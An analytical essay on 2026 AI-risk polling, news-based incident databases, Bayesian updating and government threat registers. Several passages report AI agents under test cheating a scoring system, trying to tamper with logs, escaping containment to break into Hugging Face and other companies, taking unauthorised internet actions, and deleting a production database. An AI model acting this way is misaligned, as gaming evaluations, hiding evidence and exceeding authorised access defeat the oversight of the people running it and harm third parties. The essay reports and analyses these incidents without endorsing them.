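Many online polls draw on opt-in panels, whose members volunteered to take surveys. As with LEAP's public sample, weighting can't remove every difference between volunteers and other people, and margins of error don't cover this problem either. For a random sample of 2,064 people, the usual formula gives

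1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,064) = 2.2 percentage points,

which is exactly the margin reported for the Politico poll, so it seems to make no allowance even for weighting. The same formula gives 2.9 points for YouGov's August 2025 poll, but YouGov reports 3.8 after adjusting for its weights. A similar adjustment would raise Politico's margin to about 2.8 points.

Careless or joking answers add a little more error. Overall, 3% of respondents expected zombies to end humanity, but the share was 6% among adults under 30 and zero among those over 65. A few such answers could make up a sizeable part of a figure as small as 6%, though they would barely change one like 63%.

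The largest gap between the four polls, however, is much more likely to come from their questions than from the people who answered them. The 33% and the 73% come from Ipsos, which recruits its panel by random selection, and Quinnipiac, which normally polls by phone instead of using volunteers.

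## News coverage of AI incidents and public opinion in 2026

The two best-known public records of harm from AI both draw on news reports. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, gathers articles automatically. The AI Incident Database takes articles that people submit, and its editors combine those about the same event. Both records were already growing when AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Warnings of extinction followed in September. By then, more Americans had begun to name AI as a threat to humanity, but it is hard to tell how much the news contributed to this change, or how large a change it justified.

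### What the monitors count

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. They classify an event as an incident if an AI system led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and as a hazard if an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm. They discard the rest. The OECD gives the average number of new entries as about ten a day in one place and 30 in another. The total number of entries grew from about 16,133 at the end of June 2026 to about 19,438 in late November, or about 22 a day.

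The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can count a warning as a hazard. Of the 18 entries at the top of the monitor in late November, six recorded a warning or forecast. They included statements by the Pope on military AI, a German regulator on cyberattacks and JP Morgan on lost jobs, as well as AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic's estimate of a 50% chance of severe outcomes by 2030. More warnings can therefore raise the number of hazards even if nothing new has gone wrong, so an official who cites the growing total as support for the warnings is partly citing the warnings themselves.

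Long-running stories can also inflate the total. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to be treated as a separate event. The monitor then merges similar entries, but a story that keeps returning to the news for months, as the July break-in did, could still be counted more than once.

In February 2026, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes grew as a share of coverage, some drew attention intermittently, and others declined. Because the analysis compares shares, a harm can become more common while its theme declines. If the total number of reports doubles and a theme's share falls from 10% to 7%, the number of reports about it still rises by 40%. A regulator who moved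 staff away from that theme would be reacting to publicity about other harms.

### The missing denominator

Neither record can show how risky AI is per use, because neither counts the occasions on which people used AI and nothing went wrong. The number of reported incidents is roughly a product of three quantities:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that journalists report

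If AI use doubles and the share of harms that journalists report rises by half, the number of reported harms triples even though AI has become no more dangerous per use. Total harm has still doubled, which matters to the people harmed and to anyone running a hospital or a fraud squad. But the tripled count doesn't show that AI systems are getting harder to control.

Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. He also thinks the reports cover a small fraction of the harm that people experience. The count may therefore overstate how fast harm is growing but understate how much there is.

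The editors' searches also affect which incidents the database records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added to the database between February and April 2026, many of which had happened in earlier years. The largest group was 22 scams and consumer frauds that used synthetic media. Nine of these came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, because Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. Readers who don't know about such a search could easily mistake the four countries' 40% share of this group for their share of the world's deepfake scams.

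The OECD notes that coverage of AI incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't reliably measure harm, because it would fall if companies launched more products or investors took more interest in AI, regardless of how many people were being hurt.

News records are better evidence that a kind of harm exists, and of how it happens, than of how common it is. Atherton's list includes seven cases of AI agents or coding tools failing at ordinary work. In one, the AI deleted a company's production database. These cases show that agents with access to important systems can do damage nobody asked for, but they can't show how often this happens. None came anywhere near the severity thresholds for catastrophe.

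### Which risks reach the news

News attention to each risk varies by country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT risk repository. They first checked the model's sorting against 300 summaries they had labelled by hand. The final sample had 12,385 articles. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered three of the domains.

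| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

If governments took their priorities from the national press, South Africa's would put jobs and inequality first and Britain's would put misuse first. This may reflect different exposure to these risks, or only what editors in each country consider news. Because of paywalls and dead links, the team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it had selected, and subscription newspapers, which may cover AI differently, are largely missing.

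Loss of control belongs to a domain that also includes ordinary malfunctions. That domain appeared in 21.4% of Israeli articles and 20.0% of American ones, the highest shares among the six countries, so loss of control alone must have appeared in fewer. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the team's companion study of 27 countries, ranked existential risks fifth of six categories by amount of coverage, ahead of only environmental risks. At least until late 2024, extinction was a minor theme in news about AI's harms.

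Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from outlets on the right and 36.2% from those on the left. Outlets on the right usually wrote about people using AI to promote left-wing views, while those on the left usually wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Very few of the left-leaning articles on misuse concerned biological weapons. Misuse's place at the top of a ranking of news coverage is therefore not evidence that the articles were about engineered pandemics.

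Right-leaning outlets' coverage of AI failures focused on extinction and the loss of human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards. Yet in 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. Coverage may have changed after the study ended in October 2024, and the study included only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets. Still, the mismatch is evidence that people don't simply fear whichever risk their side's media emphasise.

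### The events of July to September

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in environments that were supposed to be sealed off from one another and from the outside world. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, and then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Neither company knew about the break-in at first.

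OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into real organisations' systems, and in September it published an assessment of their behaviour that included a fourth case. Separately, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

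The disclosures came in a run partly because companies had begun looking for incidents, and this made it seem as though AI systems had suddenly begun to misbehave everywhere at once. The date of a disclosure does not show when the break-in took place, and one of the Anthropic models involved, Opus 4.7, was already on public release.

Unlike the news databases, Anthropic's review also gives a total against which to compare the number of incidents. The three incidents involved six runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which internet access was possible, whether or not the model came across a real company's system. If models had come across one in only 60 runs, for example, they would have broken in 10% of the time. To estimate how often models break in when they have the opportunity, Anthropic would need to count the runs in which they came across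 a real system.

The warnings came in September, when Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%. In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, and that most people could then die. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, as either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to market the company through fear. Other researchers have made similar statements over several years, which makes a marketing stunt less likely, though the post could be both sincere and good publicity.

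Hubinger and Christiano were both warning about future superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less capable, and Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. People who followed the news that summer could easily have assumed that the break-ins and the warnings were about the same danger.

### What "rogue AI" runs together

TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue", and the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of extinction risk, called the season the "rogue AI summer". "Rogue" could mean that people failed to contain a system, that the system pursued its task in ways nobody had authorised, or that people could not stop it. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the 2026 cases don't all fit the same description.

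Containment failed at both companies. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Sophos has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts support much of it. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The models were following their instructions to break into machines, but they broke into the wrong ones.

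Containment can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in the British test, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it still took actions that nobody had authorised. Better isolation would not have changed how it behaved once it was online.

Anthropic came to a similar view of its own cases. Its September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although they had not tried to hide their actions. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this contradicts the company's July explanation, which blamed a misconfiguration. Both explanations can be true, since the models reached real systems through the misconfiguration and carried on out of recklessness. But the change matters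 for policy, because a company that blames only its network settings has no reason to change how it trains its models.

The OpenAI case goes further. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That aim is narrow and very far from a plan to seize power, but the agents coordinated at scale and tried to deceive the scoring system, including by attempting to tamper with logs. People rely on logs to notice problems, so tampering with them is a step towards a system that nobody can stop.

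The agents acted against their operators' intentions, but the case counts as loss of control only if nobody could reliably stop them. For a while nobody could, because nobody had noticed the attack. The incident is probably best described as a brief loss of control over systems with limited aims. It is a real warning about monitoring, but it doesn't show whether people could regain control of a more capable system that was trying to stop them.

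The evidence about motives is also weaker than the headlines suggested. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI on a case with more than 70,000 messages, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would examine whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training had taught them to behave this way. Those answers would be more useful for estimating catastrophic risk than another account of what happened in July.

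### Polls that repeated a question

Four series of American polls allow comparisons of answers from before and after at least some of these events. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI without prompting. Reuters/Ipsos asks about AI's effect on society, YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, and Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or harm in people's daily lives.

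| Series | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, named AI | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (August 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| YouGov, liberals concerned | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives concerned | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac, more harm than good | March 2026 | Almost unchanged (September 2026) |

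The clearest rise within 2026 is in unprompted mentions. Existential Risk Observatory found 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. The share then grew by about five points a year until December 2025, and by ten points in the eight months to August 2026. That latest rise equals 15 points a year, as fast as in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Each survey had only 300 participants. If the surveys had used random samples, the true size of the latest rise could plausibly be anything from three to 17 points.

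The participants were not chosen at random but came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may follow technology more closely than most Americans. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful and puts more trust in the trend. That seems right as long as the mix of people on Prolific hasn't changed much. The question also measures how readily people think of a risk rather than how likely they think it is. Someone who already gave AI a 5% chance of ending humanity may now mention it without having raised that estimate.

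The August survey came before Coxon's resignation, so the September warnings cannot have caused this rise. They may have caused a further rise, but the Observatory's series ends too early to show whether they did.

The three-point rise between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls is too small to rule out chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about four. The Straits Times also reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. If so many people heard the warnings and the general view of AI barely changed, the warnings either had little effect on that view or mostly confirmed what people already thought.

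YouGov's question has the longest history, and the concern it measures hasn't risen steadily. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. By November, YouGov found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, using almost the same wording, found 36%. AI became much more capable over those 20 months, so concern evidently doesn't just follow capability. The first poll came soon after ChatGPT's launch and a widely reported open letter, and the later fall suggests that alarm can fade when news coverage turns to other topics.

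By September 2026, concern among liberals was 19 points higher than in 2023, while concern among conservatives was almost the same. Both groups had lived through the same break-ins, so if the incidents alone had persuaded people, conservatives' concern should have risen at least a little. Political leaders may explain part of the difference. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. But the comparison covers three years and a change of president, so much of the gap could have opened before July.

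Quinnipiac University polls in March and September both found that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives, with little change between the two. This result doesn't conflict with the Observatory's, because people can become more worried about human survival without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. But it suggests that the summer's news had a limited effect on how Americans see AI in general.

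### Whether the change lasted

No poll from October to December 2026 appears to have repeated any of these questions in a way that would show whether opinion changed after September. The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. In the September poll, 39% chose "negative" and 11% "positive", and half were unsure or didn't answer. The higher negative figure in October is not evidence of a surge, because almost everyone in that poll picked a side. Among those who picked a side in September, 78% were negative.

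Almost one in four adults in Britain said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. The pollster, Opinium, asked people to explain their own behaviour, which tends to exaggerate the effect of a message. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after September would be much better evidence. If use did fall that much, AI companies should be able to see it in their data.

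### Why timing cannot identify the cause

Three possible causes of the change in opinion occurred at almost the same time: AI agents broke into companies, prominent researchers warned of extinction, and AI systems became much more capable. The Observatory suggests that the capability gains and the "rogue AI summer" both raised awareness. The data fit that view, but they would fit equally well if only one of the two had raised awareness. In the eight months between the two surveys, Americans were also souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

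The Hugging Face break-in and the gains in AI capabilities are not fully separate causes of the public's reaction. The break-in was partly a product of those gains, because it required agents that could hack, and it was also how many people learned about the gains.

A weekly survey that asked the same question each time could show whether mentions of AI jumped after OpenAI's disclosure in July, after Coxon's post in September, or after neither. Comparing people who had heard of the break-in with people who hadn't would be less informative, because those who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

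A news story can raise people's estimates of AI risk by making AI easier to recall, as in the experiments on availability, or by giving them a reason to think the risk is higher. Polls record the same rise in either case. Judging whether people overreacted requires some idea of how large a reaction the evidence would justify.

### How far an incident should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to work this out. It is simplest to use with odds:

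odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to an AI catastrophe by some date. They think a break-in like July's had a 60% chance of happening by now if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 2 to 9, and the new estimate is 2/11, or about 18%.

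That is a large change for one event, and many people should change their estimates less. The likelihood ratio depends on how much more likely the break-in is in one kind of world than in the other, and careless testing could cause one in either. With a ratio of 1.2, the estimate rises from 10% to only 12%. People who expected the incident have even less reason to change their estimates. Someone who had put the chance of such a break-in at 90% can raise a 10% estimate to 11% at most, because the new estimate cannot exceed the old one divided by the probability of the evidence. Some researchers barely changed their estimates after a summer that shocked the public, perhaps because they had already expected something similar.

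Someone who would raise their estimate from 10% to 18% after a break-in must also lower it if none happens. On the same assumptions, a period without a break-in has a 40% chance of occurring in a world heading for catastrophe and a 70% chance otherwise, so it lowers the estimate to 6%. A person who becomes more worried after every incident but never less worried after a quiet year is not following the evidence. However, Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations before anyone at the company noticed, so a year without news reports is weaker evidence than a year in which someone looked carefully and found nothing.

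Once a reader knows an event happened, later reports of it should change their risk estimate only if they contain new information. Someone who read five articles about Hugging Face and applied a likelihood ratio of 2 for each would go from an estimate of 10% to 78%. A month of headlines can have much the same effect without any explicit calculation, and people repeating one another make it worse. METR's findings on coordination and log tampering were new information, and so was Anthropic's finding that its own models had not tried to conceal anything, which should have reassured people slightly.

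Incidents at a second company are only partly independent evidence. They show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but both companies were running similar tests on similar systems, so the second set of break-ins was less surprising after the first. If the second set has a ratio of 1.3, the estimate rises from 18% to 22%. Treating it as completely independent, with another ratio of 2, would raise the estimate to 31%. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution that its three cases were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison.

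An expert's warning can lead to the same double counting. If a researcher is alarmed partly because of the break-ins, a reader who has already allowed for them should give the warning less weight. The warning then adds only what the researcher knows and the reader doesn't, such as how poorly the safeguards work inside the company. That knowledge could matter a great deal, but readers can't tell from a bare figure such as "more than 10%" how much of it rests on private knowledge.

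The calculation so far does not separate types of catastrophe. Suppose the 10% consists of 6% for misuse and 4% for loss of control, with no overlap. Suppose also that, compared with futures without a catastrophe, the July break-in was twice as likely in futures with a loss-of-control catastrophe but only 1.1 times as likely in futures with a misuse catastrophe. Some increase for misuse makes sense because people could direct the same hacking skills at targets of their choice.

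| Outcome | Before | Likelihood, relative to no catastrophe | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through misuse | 6% | 1.1 | 6.3% |
| Catastrophe through loss of control | 4% | 2 | 7.6% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 1 | 86.0% |

The total rises to about 14%, compared with 18% when the odds of the whole 10% are doubled. Loss of control also overtakes misuse as the larger risk, which could change what a government does first. Nearly all of the small increase in misuse risk comes from cyberattacks. Agents that cheat on a hacking test reveal almost nothing about whether a terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen, so someone whose fear of engineered pandemics rose sharply that summer would need a different reason for it.

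## How governments rank AI threats and respond to headline events

Official threat lists help determine which dangers get a planning scenario, a responsible department and a response plan. The latest British, European and American lists treat AI very differently. Officials finished all three before the break-ins of summer 2026 could influence them, so the lists show how governments saw AI threats before those headlines.

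### How the UK register scores a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, from flooding to chemical attacks. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands in the table come from the government's guide to the register, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the deaths and costs come from its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

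| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

In the UK's National Risk Register, likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious threats, which can change faster. Impact combines seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services, so a scenario can score highly without killing many people. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A cyber attack on water infrastructure, one of several new scenarios, scores 4 and 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber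 Warnings*.

The top impact score, 5, covers any disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everyone, so the scale does not distinguish catastrophe from extinction, a difference that matters a great deal in arguments about p(doom).

### AI as a factor in other risks

The register gives AI no score of its own because it scores only "acute" risks, sudden events that may need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it separately. Departments must still explain how chronic risks affect each acute one. For AI, the guide's main example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate and enable less skilled attackers to carry out.

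The AI entry in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and cyber attacks, and links AI to the design of biological weapons. It gives no probability or impact score, and it doesn't mention loss of control. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the government's risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't commit to including them but said that a separate AI risk register, kept by the science department, did. The additions the government announced in July included no loss-of-control scenarios.

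There are good reasons to treat AI as a factor in other risks. A hospital that loses power needs the same generators whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent caused the blackout, and listing an AI-designed pathogen only under biological attacks avoids counting it twice. The approach also fitted an earlier official forecast, though that forecast ran only to 2025. In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the UK government judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.

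Loss of control doesn't fit this approach well. For a deliberate attack, officials estimate the likelihood from the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had plenty of capability, but nobody had told them to attack it, and the break-in wasn't an ordinary accident either. An official would have to decide which method to use, and even whether to look two years ahead or five. A break-in by AI agents still meets the register's definition of an acute risk, because it is a sudden event that may need an emergency response.

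Treating AI as a factor also hides how much risk it adds. The new scenarios for cyber attacks on data centres, water and the police all have a likelihood score of 4. If AI raised the chance of each from 8% to 20%, the expected number of such attacks would rise from 0.24 to 0.6, but all three scores would stay at 4.

The register includes risks that are unlikely or hard to estimate, so neither low probability nor uncertainty can explain why AI has no entry. It lists a national power outage, which the guide describes as unlikely but catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new entry for a digital outage has a likelihood of anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Officials may have good reasons to distrust the LEAP experts' median estimate of a 0.3% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, but if the government accepted it, that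 scenario would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the register's scale.

### The European and American lists

The European Union names AI threats directly. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

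- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

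The code doesn't rank these risks or include estimates of their likelihood. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must gauge likelihood and severity and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The legal definition of a systemic risk refers to "significant impact" on the EU market but doesn't specify a number of deaths.

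The code is far more precise about harm that has already happened. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. A single death is enough to require a report, whereas the expert panels' thresholds for catastrophe start at a million deaths.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its list of threats, the *Annual Threat Assessment*, in March. It deals mainly with threats over the next year. Its section on AI is mostly about competition with China, which aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. The agencies also write that humans must keep control of the machines, and that developers need to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. They don't describe how control might fail or how much harm would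 follow.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) rightly notes that AI is more prominent in the assessment and that the assessment omits disinformation. But "top global threat" could mislead readers, because AI is not on the agencies' list of top concerns for the US homeland, which names organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction.

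| | UK register, 2026 | EU code, 2025 | US assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse | A factor in cyber attacks and other risks | Weapons, cyber offence and manipulation | Military, cyber and weapons uses, mostly as competition between states |
| Loss of control | No separate entry | One of the four named risks | A general warning |
| Probability | For other scenarios, not for AI | None; companies make their own estimates | None for AI |
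| Severity threshold | National impact; top score above 1,000 deaths | "Significant impact", with no number | None for AI |
| Period covered | Two or five years | No fixed period | Mainly one year |

The British register leaves AI out of its risk ranking, and the European code names AI threats without ranking them. Neither document therefore supports a claim that a government considers loss of control more or less serious than AI-assisted bioterrorism.

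### When an event changes policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Such an event helps groups that want change, because their opponents can no longer keep the problem from getting attention.

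A disaster seldom changes the law by itself. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that it mattered whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers pressed for better preparation after earthquakes. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group lobbied for prevention, and Congress mostly debated relief. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) had stressed that a proposal must also be ready. Politicians are usually willing to act only for a short time, so a group that starts writing its plan after the disaster is likely to miss the opportunity.

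The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill met all three conditions. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons. Environmental groups were already well organised. Congress had been debating oil-spill liability for about 15 years, but couldn't agree whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In August 1990, after several more spills, both chambers passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it. The act let states keep their stricter laws, increased tanker owners' liability and required double hulls, an idea that dated from the 1970s.

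In this case, attention did lead to lasting law. The act is still in force, and its phase-out of single-hulled tankers continued until 2015, long after news coverage of the spill had faded. Tanker spills in US waters fell sharply, but they were also falling in much of the world, so the act can't explain the whole decline.

The same law also shows how an event can narrow attention. Congress wrote it with tankers in mind and capped the damages an offshore drilling company would normally owe at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The cap now looked far too low. The House of Representatives passed a bill on offshore drilling that summer, but it died in the Senate. Regulators tightened the drilling rules in 2016 and relaxed some of them in 2019. *Deepwater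 Horizon* therefore led to less lasting change than the *Exxon Valdez*, even though the disaster was much larger and a proposal was ready.

Unlike an oil spill, which everyone can see, an AI incident often becomes a focusing event only when it is disclosed, and a company may choose when to disclose it. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed the July break-in at first. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

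### Four responses in late 2026

| Response | Main threat addressed | Event cited | Was it drafted before the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US ban on superintelligence, September | Loss of control | Unclear | Unclear, but the idea is older |
| White House accord, September | Weak safety controls at AI companies, whatever the threat | Unclear | Unclear, but similar commitments are older |
| UK call for international principles, November | Loss of control | A possible future tipping point | Unclear, but the concern is older |
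| Australian plans for tighter rules, autumn | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Medicare portal breach | No, but the government had proposed broader rules in 2024 |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. The bill came two months after the July break-in and in the same month as Coxon's resignation, but the Future of Life Institute had already published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

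The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is not specifically about the same danger. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Good internal controls could reduce both misuse and loss of control. The approach was not new, since seven AI companies had promised the Biden administration outside testing in July 2023, and the EU code requires independent evaluation in most cases.

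In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may be near a tipping point at which it starts to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The government's separate AI risk register already included loss of control in February, and in March the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress.

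Australia's response has the clearest link to an event. The prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reports that the government is planning a crackdown. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing law. If it now revives the guardrails, the breach will have helped to reverse a decision, which would be much better evidence that an event influenced policy than the passage of a law that was already planned.

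### Telling influence from coincidence

UK officials have named the events behind several changes to the register. In the guide, they attribute the new "digital resilience failure" entry to lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, and say that the power-outage entry draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The 2025 register mentioned the IT outage in its foreword, but the new entry did not appear until a year later. The government also removed the entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies after Britain reduced its dependence on them, according to Defence Online (2026).

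The evidence about what prompted the American measures is mostly their timing. As with public opinion, timing can't separate the effects of the break-ins, the warnings and AI's growing capabilities, and the approaching midterm elections may also have influenced politicians. Laws on loss of control were also appearing before the incidents. In a report on preparing for that threat, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's Senate Bill 53, the AI Risk Evaluation Act proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU code. California enacted its law ten months before the July break-in, so some new rules would probably have followed in 2026 even if the agents had stayed inside their test.

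A measure's content can also suggest what prompted it. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Burnham's tipping point and Hubinger's September warning concern the same danger, whereas the agents in the July break-in were not improving themselves. This suggests that the warnings shaped these two proposals more than the break-in did. But the evidence is weak, because researchers have discussed self-improving machines since the 1960s. Dated drafts would be stronger evidence, as would records of politicians opposing a measure in June and supporting it in October.

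### Two readings of the same record

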